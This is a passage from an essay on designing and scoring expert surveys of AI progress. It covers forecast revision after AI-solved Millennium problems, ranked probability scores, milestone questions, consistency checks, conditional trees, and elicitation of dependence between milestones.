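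The first proof is very close to the task in the 2023 survey. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran its model on all six remaining Millennium problems, with up to 10,000 AI agents working at once for about 88 hours. The role of human input is partly disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked with Alpöge on related problems, said that OpenAI started only after hearing about their work. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen that work before its release, but could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had improved its models. The Riemann proof was a collaboration and fits the panel's looser wording better.

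Even OpenAI hadn't expected the model to solve any of the six, according to the company's Noam Brown. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic wrote that Claude couldn't resolve it. A lack of visible progress was therefore poor evidence that the milestone was far away.

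Someone who had expected these problems to be solved last should not shorten every other forecast by the same factor. The mathematical milestone took three years instead of 27, a ninth of the forecast time. Dividing the 24-year forecast for HLMI by nine would have put its arrival by the summer of 2026, and it didn't arrive by then. At least part of the surprise must therefore be specific to mathematics. One plausible reason is that a computer can check a proof, so an AI system can try many approaches and find out reliably which ones work, which it can't do for tasks like a conversation with a client.

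How much a forecaster revises should depend on how likely they think it is that mathematics is unusually easy for AI. Suppose the office-work forecaster had given an early solution a 60% chance if AI research was going fast and 5% if it was going slowly. The solution then raises the chance of fast research from 50% to 92%, and the chance of client work by the end of 2032 from 40% to 65%. If the forecaster had also given a 50% chance that mathematics is unusually easy for AI, in which case an early solution was 80% likely at either speed, the solution would raise the chance of fast research only to 62%, and of client work to 47%.

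The numbers are invented to illustrate a real disagreement. Someone who thinks general progress in AI solved these problems should move nearly all their dates earlier. Someone who thinks mathematics was a special case should mostly change their view of which milestones will be slow. The second person may hardly move their date for all office work, since solving a Millennium problem was never one of its requirements.

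### Scoring a date-range split

Forecasters can also learn from how well their earlier forecasts did. The ranked probability score suits a date-range split because it takes account of how far a forecast was from the actual date. For the end of each range k, let F_k be the forecaster's cumulative probability, and let O_k be 1 if the target has arrived by then and 0 if it hasn't. The score is

RPS = (F_1 − O_1)² + (F_2 − O_2)² + … ,

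and lower is better. If the target arrives in 2035, a forecaster who was certain of 2029–2032 scores 1, and one who was certain of an arrival by the end of 2028 scores 2. A rule that ignored the order of the ranges would treat them as equally wrong.

The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the chance of arrival by some date is p but writes F, they should expect the squared error for that date to average

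p(1 − F)² + (1 − p)F²,

which is lowest when F = p. The table applies the score to three possible records for the office-work forecaster, again assuming independent milestones.

| Record | Score if AI arrives in 2030 | Score if AI arrives in 2035 | Average score if the forecaster's beliefs are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole target | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Client work alone | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
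| Equal-weight mixture | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The mixture scores best if AI arrives in 2030, so a single outcome can give the wrong record the best score. On average, though, using the slowest milestone's probabilities worsens this forecaster's score only slightly, while using the mixture worsens it a lot. A bare "2034" can't be scored this way unless the surveyor assumes the forecaster was certain of it.

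It takes decades to learn much from the scores of forecasts with medians in the 2040s, and even longer for those with medians in the 2110s. The terms for early dates can be scored first, but they barely distinguish one forecaster from another. If the target hasn't been reached after ten years, someone who gave it a 5% chance by then has a squared error only 0.0024 larger than someone who gave it 1%.

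Official recognition can add years even after AI reaches a milestone. The panel's question about Millennium problems counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that Clay requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. For the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved before 2026, recognition came seven years after publication. People might also dispute whether the Navier–Stokes proof solves the intended problem. Scientific American reports that it solves the problem as written, but some experts may see a loophole because it relies on an external force that many of them had not imagined as part of the problem.

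These rules can make a good forecast of AI score badly. Two years after September 2026 is September 2028, so the question of whether AI will solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no". If it does, Mayland, who had read the rules and gave 2%, will have a squared error of 0.0004, while someone who foresaw the proofs but missed the rules and gave 70% would have a squared error of 0.49. Asking separately for the date of the proof and the date of recognition would show which of the two a forecaster had misjudged.

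### Early feedback from components

Forecasts for component milestones and other near-term signs of progress can be scored much sooner. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people had made in an AI Digest survey. Most respondents were fairly junior, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Forecast for end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
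|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

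Within a year, the forecasters could see that they had been nearly right about research tasks and mathematics, had underestimated cybersecurity and revenue, and had overestimated public concern. Misjudging the overall speed of progress would not easily explain such mixed errors. Forecasters can also correct the specific assumptions behind them. For example, some had expected companies to avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores.

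The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Short-term questions can also become impossible to score. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

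A good score on the components is only weak evidence that a forecaster is right about the whole target. People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later, and the later group's small advantage was statistically insignificant. Epoch AI points out that two forecasters can agree about benchmarks and disagree about how much benchmarks matter. RE-Bench tasks, for instance, are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike most real AI research. A year of results can't settle that disagreement if both forecasters predicted the same scores.

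Component scores also don't measure how well people combine milestones, and the marble experiments suggest that people make their worst errors there. Surveyors could test this with a joint target that resolves soon, such as AI reaching the median forecast on all five benchmarks by the end of the year. In 2025 AI reached four of the five but fell seven points short on SWE-bench Verified, so the joint target would have failed. A respondent who gave each benchmark a 50% chance and treated them as independent should have put the chance of all five at 3%, while a weakest-link reading would have given 50%. One result proves little, but a survey that asked several joint questions every year could show fairly soon whether respondents' combined forecasts are too high.

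## Questions that record both the date and the last milestone

To learn when a forecaster expects the target capability and what they expect to delay it, a surveyor has to ask about both. The table lists six proposed questions. Several resemble questions in existing surveys, but nobody has tested them as a set. The answers are those of the hypothetical office-work forecaster, assuming independent milestones.

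| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. How likely is it that AI will ever be able to do any remote office job? | 85% |
| 2. How likely is this by the end of 2028, 2032 and 2040? | 1%, 22%, 72% |
| 3. What must AI still become able to do first? Name up to three things and say how likely each is by the end of 2032. | Week-long work 90%, learning on the job 60%, live client work 40% |
| 4. Does AI need all of these, or do they belong to different cases, of which only one will turn out to be true? | It needs all of them |
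| 5. If AI does become able to do any remote office job, how likely is each of these to come last? | Client work 55%, learning on the job 35%, week-long work 10% |
| 6. Suppose you learn that AI has mastered the likeliest last item by the end of next year. By what year would the whole job then have a 50% chance? | 2032 |

The first question separates "later" from "never". The forecaster gave 72% by 2040 and 85% for "ever", so the remaining 28% splits into 13% for "later" and 15% for "never". A surveyor who wants a deadline could replace "ever" with "before 2100", as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did.

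The second question comes before any mention of milestones so that thinking about them can't influence the answer. It uses calendar years because they stay the same from one survey to the next. AI Impacts asks about a number of years from the date of the survey, so analysts need fitted curves to compare its rounds. Adamczewski points out that respondents never saw those curves. With this question, the surveyor can show each respondent how their answers divide the probability among date ranges, along with the median this implies (mid-2037 in this case), and ask whether they agree with both. A survey in December 2026 should probably add the end of 2027 as a fourth date, since some forecasters now expect major milestones by then.

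The third question lets respondents name the milestones themselves because they disagree about what AI still lacks. One probability per milestone is enough for a basic check on the overall forecast. Three milestones may not be a complete list, so the fifth question should also offer "something else" as an option, which the hypothetical forecaster would give 0%.

The surveyor asks the fourth question because some people will list alternative cases even when asked what AI "must" be able to do. Instead of the last two questions, the surveyor should ask these respondents for the probability of each case and a forecast for the whole under each one. The answer to the fourth question also determines which of the records compared earlier fits the forecast.

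The fifth answer contains information that a record of "client work, 2034" would lose. The forecaster thinks client work is the likeliest to come last, but gives a 45% chance that something else will. (These figures come from drawing straight lines between the forecaster's probabilities, and assuming a 95% chance that AI ever masters learning on the job and a 90% chance that it ever masters client work.)

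The sixth question shows how much the date depends on the expected last milestone. Early success with client work would bring the forecaster's median forward by about five years. If client work were the only remaining obstacle, the answer would be 2027. If the answer were still 2037, the surveyor should ask what else is holding AI back. The question uses the wording "suppose you learn" so that respondents also treat early success as evidence about the speed of AI research.

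Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions, but their reason is that a bare probability gives officials little information about whether their decisions would change it. If AI does master client work early, surveyors who return to the same respondents can also check whether they revise their forecasts as they said they would. This seems feasible, since 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first and the eighth survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, about nine months apart.

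### Automatic checks

Survey software can check three things while the respondent is still there to explain an answer. Probabilities must never fall over time, and none can exceed the probability that the target capability ever arrives:

1% ≤ 22% ≤ 72% ≤ 85%.

The probabilities for the date ranges and "never" must add up to 100%. For the hypothetical forecaster they are

1% + 21% + 50% + 13% + 15% = 100%.

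If the software calculates the ranges by subtraction, they will always add up, but if respondents can edit them, the software needs to check the total again.

The chance that AI can do the whole job by a given date must also not exceed the chance of any required milestone by that date. Suppose the forecaster overestimates the chance that AI will meet all three requirements by the end of 2032, and puts it at 44%. That fails the check, because client work has only a 40% chance by then. The software should display a question such as "You gave a 44% chance that AI can do any remote office job by the end of 2032, but only a 40% chance that it can deal with clients live, which you said the job requires. Could AI do the job without dealing with clients live?"

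If the respondent says yes, client work is not a requirement and should come off the list, perhaps with a note of what could replace it. If the respondent says no, one of the two probabilities has to change, and the respondent should choose which. The software should not lower 44% to 40% automatically, because the respondent may have been too pessimistic about client work. Surveyors should also keep the original answers so they can measure how often people make this mistake.

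The software can't catch every wrong answer. It would find no contradiction if the forecaster had copied the 40% for client work as the answer for the whole. But that would mean AI has everything else by the end of 2032 in every future in which it can deal with clients by then. A surveyor could reasonably question this, because the forecaster also thinks there is a 45% chance that something other than client work will come last.

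### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a method that resembles the sixth question. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three highly skilled forecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named earlier events that would change this probability a lot, and estimated what it would be if each one happened. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events and the revised probabilities. The researchers turned the interviewees' suggestions into 75 forecasting questions.

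McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative each question was by how much a forecaster would expect to learn from its answer. The main version of the score is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about the final outcome that the answer would remove on average. A question about an event that would change the forecast dramatically still scores badly if the event is very unlikely to happen.

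For the hypothetical office-work forecaster, finding out whether AI can deal with clients live by the end of 2032 would remove about 47% of the uncertainty, measured by entropy, about whether it can do the whole job by then. The figure is 25% for learning on the job and 5% for week-long work, which the forecaster already expects. In this example, the most informative milestone is also the one most likely to come last.

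Eight forecasters with excellent records rated some of the interview questions. Seven of them later rated most of the comparison questions, which were popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among questions for 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

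With only eight forecasters, one person could have a large effect on the averages, and much of the top-rated 2030 question's score came from one strong opinion. The comparison also favored the interview questions, because the same forecasters had helped select most of them for being informative, whereas McCaslin and colleagues chose the website questions mainly for their popularity. The result is therefore better evidence for interviews followed by careful selection than for interviews alone. It does suggest that asking people what would change their minds can produce useful questions that popular websites lack.

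The study also shows why automatic checks are needed. Even these forecasters often started with conditional answers implying that an earlier event and extinction were more likely to both happen than extinction was to happen at all. The software detected these answers and prompted the forecasters to revise them.

### Asking how milestones are related

The six questions do not directly measure whether milestones tend to come early or late together. Respondents are supposed to allow for this when they forecast the date by which all the milestones will be reached. A surveyor who would rather calculate that date from forecasts for each milestone has to ask respondents about this tendency, and statisticians have developed ways to do so.

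SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a package of documents, templates and software for obtaining probability distributions from experts, usually in a group. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes a typical session. The experts practice on a toy problem, declare any vested interests and discuss the evidence they will use. Each expert then makes judgements separately. The group discusses the results and agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe.

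To measure how two quantities are related, Oakley (2024), in *Eliciting Dependent Distributions using Multivariate Normal Copulas*, uses a concordance probability, the chance that both fall on the same side of their medians. For AI milestones, the surveyor would ask how likely it is that learning on the job and client work both come earlier than the forecaster's median years, or both later. An answer of 50% means independence, and 100% means that they always come early or late together. Oakley converts the answer p into a correlation with the formula

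r = sin(2π(p/2 − 0.25)).

If the office-work forecaster answers 75%, the correlation is 0.71. Oakley uses a normal copula, a standard way of joining separate distributions, which then gives a 35% chance of having both abilities by the end of 2032, compared with 24% if they were independent. With week-long work included as an independent requirement, the answer to this one extra question raises the forecast for the whole job from 22% to 32%.

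The method gets harder as the list of milestones grows, because the expert has to give an answer for every pair and the answers have to be consistent with each other. In one of Oakley's examples, an expert gives concordance probabilities of 80% for the first and second quantities, 70% for the first and third, and 10% for the second and third. These answers are incompatible because if the second and third quantities both tend to move with the first, they can't move in opposite directions nearly all the time. The software reports that the last answer would have to be between 50% and 90%. Oakley advises against using the method for more than three quantities.

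*Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest* (Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues, 2022) describes a workshop on an asthma drug where experts used this approach and another, in which they judged one quantity after assuming a value for the other. Their forecasts agreed well with the later trial results. This is encouraging, but it was one workshop, and drug companies had run that kind of trial many times.

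According to *Elicitation of Rank Correlations with Probabilities of Concordance*, experts in building management also found concordance questions accessible, but some struggled when the questions didn't specify other relevant factors. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) concludes that methods for asking about dependence are still underdeveloped. If experts have no defensible view of how the quantities are related, the paper suggests using upper and lower bounds like those calculated earlier for the office-work forecaster.

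### Costs, and the case for one plain question

The six questions require eleven numbers, three short descriptions and a choice between two options. AI Impacts needs only three numbers for a forecast of HLMI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* uses more detailed surveys. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three, which had five or six forecasting questions each and also asked for written reasons. The panel pays experts about $167 per survey, so paying 300 experts at that rate would cost around $50,000.

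Some experts drop out even when paid. The number who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first round and the second, and by another 4% in the third. The survey's length is unlikely to have helped, though it may not have been the main cause. McCaslin and colleagues found that experts were willing to suggest events in interviews but much less enthusiastic about rating the resulting questions.

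People who do finish may give numbers that look more precise than their beliefs. A respondent who has never considered which milestone will come last can still type 55%. When McCaslin and colleagues had forecasters judge questions in about a minute each, those judgments only weakly predicted the ratings in the longer survey. Surveyors could round the answers to the fifth question to the nearest 10%, or report only which milestone each person thinks is most likely to come last.

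Asking for the overall forecast first also has a drawback, because respondents give it before they have thought carefully about what AI needs. Many of the experts in the conditional-tree interviews said that the exercise made them think in new ways. Surveyors can let respondents revise the forecast at the end and record both versions. They can compare the first version with answers from surveys that never mention milestones, while the revised version may be better informed.

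For many purposes, one question about when all the milestones will be reached is enough. If policymakers want to know whether AI researchers expect a capability sooner than they did two years ago, they will learn more from a short question with unchanged wording, put to thousands of people, than from a detailed form that only a few hundred finish. A large sample also lets them compare groups, such as researchers in industry and academia. But it can't correct a mistake that most respondents share, and the short question doesn't record which milestone they expect last.

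A large survey could combine the two approaches by asking everyone the first two questions and a random tenth of respondents the other four. With 2,000 respondents, 200 would answer the full set. If half of them expected learning on the job to come last, the standard error of that share would be about 3.5 percentage points, precise enough to show what most researchers see as the main obstacle.

### An experiment to compare the records

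Surveyors could test whether the additional questions improve forecasts. They would need targets that have a real chance of being reached within two years and that each depend on several components. One might be an AI agent that can complete week-long software projects, passes a test of computer use and costs less than a human contractor. The surveyors should define the components themselves, so that everyone forecasts the same thing, and randomly assign each respondent to one of three forms.

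| Form | What the respondent gives | Forecast to score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole first | Probabilities for the whole by three dates, then for each component | The first answer for the whole |
| Parts first | Probabilities for each component, assuming the earlier ones are met, then for the whole | The final answer for the whole, and separately the product of the parts |
| Latest date only | The component they expect last, and its probability by the same three dates | That component's probabilities |

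The surveyors could compare the answers immediately. Suppose the average answers match the hypothetical forecaster's figures for the end of 2034, with people who forecast the whole giving it 31% and people who see only the latest-date form giving its slowest component 50%. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and 100 people answer each form, the standard error of this 19-point gap would be about 3.5 points, so the surveyors could detect it easily.

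Finding out which form is more accurate takes much longer. If 31% is the right probability, a forecast of 50% has an expected squared error only 0.036 larger than a forecast of 31%. For a single target, the difference in squared error has a standard deviation of about 0.176, almost five times as much. The surveyors would need about 95 independent targets before the average difference reached twice its standard error. In practice they would need more, because a surge in AI progress could cause many of the targets to be reached early. Adding respondents would not solve this problem, so the experiment should run for several years with new targets in each round.

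Some of the targets should require only one of several components. For these, using the latest component date should produce forecasts that are too late, and people who underestimate the chance that at least one route works will also forecast too late on the other forms. The surveyors should also record how long each form takes and how many people abandon it. Because the targets resolve soon, the surveyors can pay respondents partly for accuracy, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does. If the latest-date form is almost as accurate and much quicker, it may be the better choice for a large survey of capabilities that need every component.
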